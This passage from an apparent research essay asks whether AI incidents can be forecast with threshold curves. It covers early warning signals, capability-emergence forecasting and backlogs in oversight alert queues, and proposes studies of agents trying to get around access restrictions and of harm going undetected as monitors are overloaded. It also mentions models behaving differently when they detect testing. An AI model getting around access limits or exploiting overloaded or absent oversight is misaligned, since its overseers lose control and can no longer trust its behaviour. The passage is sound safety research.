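x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The correlation between successive readings equals φ, and the variance of x equals the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². A disturbance halves in one step at φ = 0.5 but takes 69 steps to halve at φ = 0.99, where the variance is almost 40 times as high. An engineer could therefore detect a shrinking safety margin even if no failures have occurred.

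Early warning signals work in at least some machines. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 flights of a drone with 0%, 10% or 15% propeller damage. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% damage, and sometimes did at 15%. A rotor-speed correlation reading from flights with 15% damage was higher than one from undamaged flights 76% of the time, compared with 59% for 10% damage. These differences are clear across many flights, but a single reading would be an unreliable alarm. The method also needs readings from an undamaged drone for comparison, and doesn't show how far away the threshold is.

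In a follow-up, *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart balancing an upright pole. They increased the force tipping the pole over and ran the simulation 100 times at each setting.

| Tipping force (normal = 1) | Median correlation between readings | Runs in which the pole fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 0% |
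| 2.0 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | Not reported | 98% |

Someone who counted only falls would have had no warning before the last row, even though the correlation had been rising since the force was at its normal level.

AI incidents may not give this kind of warning. The method requires a gradual approach to instability, and van Beers and colleagues say it can't be expected to work for sudden faults. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes gradual tipping from cases where a random shock tips a system or conditions change too quickly for it to adjust. Anthropic's July incidents were more like a shock, since they began when somebody left internet access switched on.

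Two theoretical papers give further reasons for doubt. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting parts, the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that models trained on their own output lose diversity abruptly, with no earlier rise in variance or correlation. That conclusion rests on assumptions about feedback and novelty that real models may not meet, but it shows that a threshold can exist without these warning signs.

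Oversight is a more promising place to look for slowing down, because alerts form a queue. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff could not review flagged training environments as fast as new problems appeared. If alerts arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time, a standard queueing model gives an average of u/(1 − u) unfinished alerts, where u is the share of the team's capacity in use. The average backlog is 1 at 50% of capacity, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. A company could measure its backlog today, but growth would be a sign only of overloaded staff, not of a more dangerous model.

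### Forecasting new abilities during training

Researchers have also looked for warnings that a model is about to gain an ability. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns to handle new ones. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a geometric signal appeared before this change in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. Only one run failed to grok, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that such signals separated runs that grokked from those that didn't only in retrospect. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found that another indicator explained about half of the variation in the time remaining until grokking.

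*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful test of these forecasts. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting points, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. Models first develop a simpler component that attends to the previous token. When this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which models gained the full ability. The median notice was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A forecast based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

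Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The predicted interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But in another language, where the simpler component was useful for a different reason, the rule raised a false alarm in all 10 runs that could never gain the full ability. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in behaviour. In separate grokking experiments, monitors tuned to avoid false alarms under one training method gave no useful warning when the method changed.

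Developers of large models often change their training methods, and for most of the dangerous abilities they don't know which component comes before the ability itself. Howe's method would also predict when a model becomes able to do something, but the incident rate depends on how often the model does it.

### The conditions for a successful fit

The curves in older safety fields depend on a measurable dose, known exposure, comparable units, a stable outcome and a response that doesn't adapt. Some of these conditions hold for AI in some settings.

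Capability can only partly be measured like a dose. Two laboratories that run the same test should get similar scores, but equal gaps in score can reflect unequal gaps in capability, and scores are least precise for the strongest models. The scores also don't measure differences in training, which were enough to make one of Anthropic's models willing to attack.

Exposure is mostly known only to the companies. Public conversations can partly make up for this. With WildChat, outside researchers could estimate many of OpenAI's misbehaviour rates to within a factor of three, but agents rely on private files and tools that no public dataset reproduces.

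The lack of comparable units is a more serious problem. Toxicologists can test hundreds of similar animals at each dose, but each model provides only one point on a curve of incident rate against capability, even if a billion conversations measure its rate very precisely. Incidents can also share a cause outside the model. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, so a comparison of the models involved could partly reflect that partner's methods.

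A company that keeps its transcripts can measure the same outcome over time. It can define the harm once and run the same grader over old and new conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. Researchers using public databases can't do this for incidents that nobody recorded.

AI fails the last condition most clearly, because companies strengthen safeguards as models approach a capability threshold. The observed curve would therefore reflect both the hazard and the companies' response to it. It would still be useful for predicting incidents under the same safeguard policy, but not for deciding whether to relax that policy.

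The analogy works best in narrow areas. Self-driving cars have mandatory crash reports and measured mileage, and a collision means much the same thing from one year to the next, so researchers could fit crash rates against software versions on the same roads. Fixed tests also work well because researchers can give the same tasks to models released years apart. The curve would then describe behaviour in the test, which may differ from behaviour in use if models detect that they are being tested.

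Dose-response curves can also help people plan when nobody knows which curve is right. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would halve the harm from the next model. If three plausible curves put that harm at $5 million, $10 million and $40 million, the safeguard is worth buying under all of them. If the lowest estimate were $3 million, the choice would depend on the curve, and better data would be worth paying for. Radiation regulators similarly base policy on the linear model at doses where they can't measure the effect.

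### A study that could work

A threshold curve would be much more likely to fit one harm in one setting than AI incidents as a whole. For example, researchers could count the tasks in which a coding agent tries at least once to get around access restrictions. They should include attempts that safeguards block, since otherwise improved safeguards would make the agents appear better behaved.

The denominator would be the number of tasks that an agent can't finish without access it lacks. Researchers should decide which tasks qualify before any model sees them, because otherwise a model that creates more obstacles for itself would change its denominator. They would also choose the capability test in advance and run it several times on each model to estimate the test's error.

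A company could then assign qualifying tasks at random among several models already in use. When it releases a new model, it could give groups of customers access in different weeks, in random order. A change in the news or in the monitoring software would affect users of old and new models alike, so comparing them within the same week would largely remove its effect. Keeping one old model in service throughout would show how much the incident rate changes while capability stays the same. If an incident forces a pause, the company should record how many tasks each model had completed before it.

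The researchers would write down the competing curves before seeing the results: no change, a steady rise, an S-curve and a hockey stick. They would fit each one without the newest model, predict that model's rate and score the predictions. For k incidents in n tasks and a predicted probability p, the usual score is:

score = k × ln p + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)

Researchers would choose the curve with the highest score. The comparison should also include a forecast that repeats the previous model's rate, which OpenAI's deployment simulation failed to beat overall. The score as written treats tasks as the only source of random variation, so a million tasks could make one curve look overwhelmingly better. Researchers also have to account for differences between models that are unrelated to capability.

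Suppose a new model has 60 incidents in a million tasks, while one curve predicted 50 and another predicted 20. The simple score favours the first curve by a factor of billions. If models' incident rates are typically within a factor of two of the true curve, the evidence favours the first curve by only about 3 to 1.

This variation between models determines how large the study must be. Suppose capability scores span about 30 points and the incident rate doubles every 10 points. With eight models, the estimated slope would be almost three times its standard error, enough to show that the rate rises. But suppose the same total increase occurred only in the upper half of the range. Data from eight models would favour this late rise over a steady one by only about 2 to 1 on average, even if the researchers knew where the bend was. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 30 models.

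No company is likely to have 30 comparable models in use at once. Researchers could instead test 30 models, including open models and older commercial ones, on saved tasks. They could then use the three or four models in live use to check whether the simulated incident rates match real ones. If the rates don't match, the larger sample would only locate a threshold in the simulation.

A smaller experiment could vary the safeguards instead of the model. In a closed simulation, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks while randomly setting its monitoring team's workload at 50%, 80%, 95% or 110% of capacity. They would control the workload as toxicologists control a dose, and could repeat each level thousands of times without waiting for another model. The results would show whether undetected harm rises steadily with the workload or stays low until the team runs out of time.
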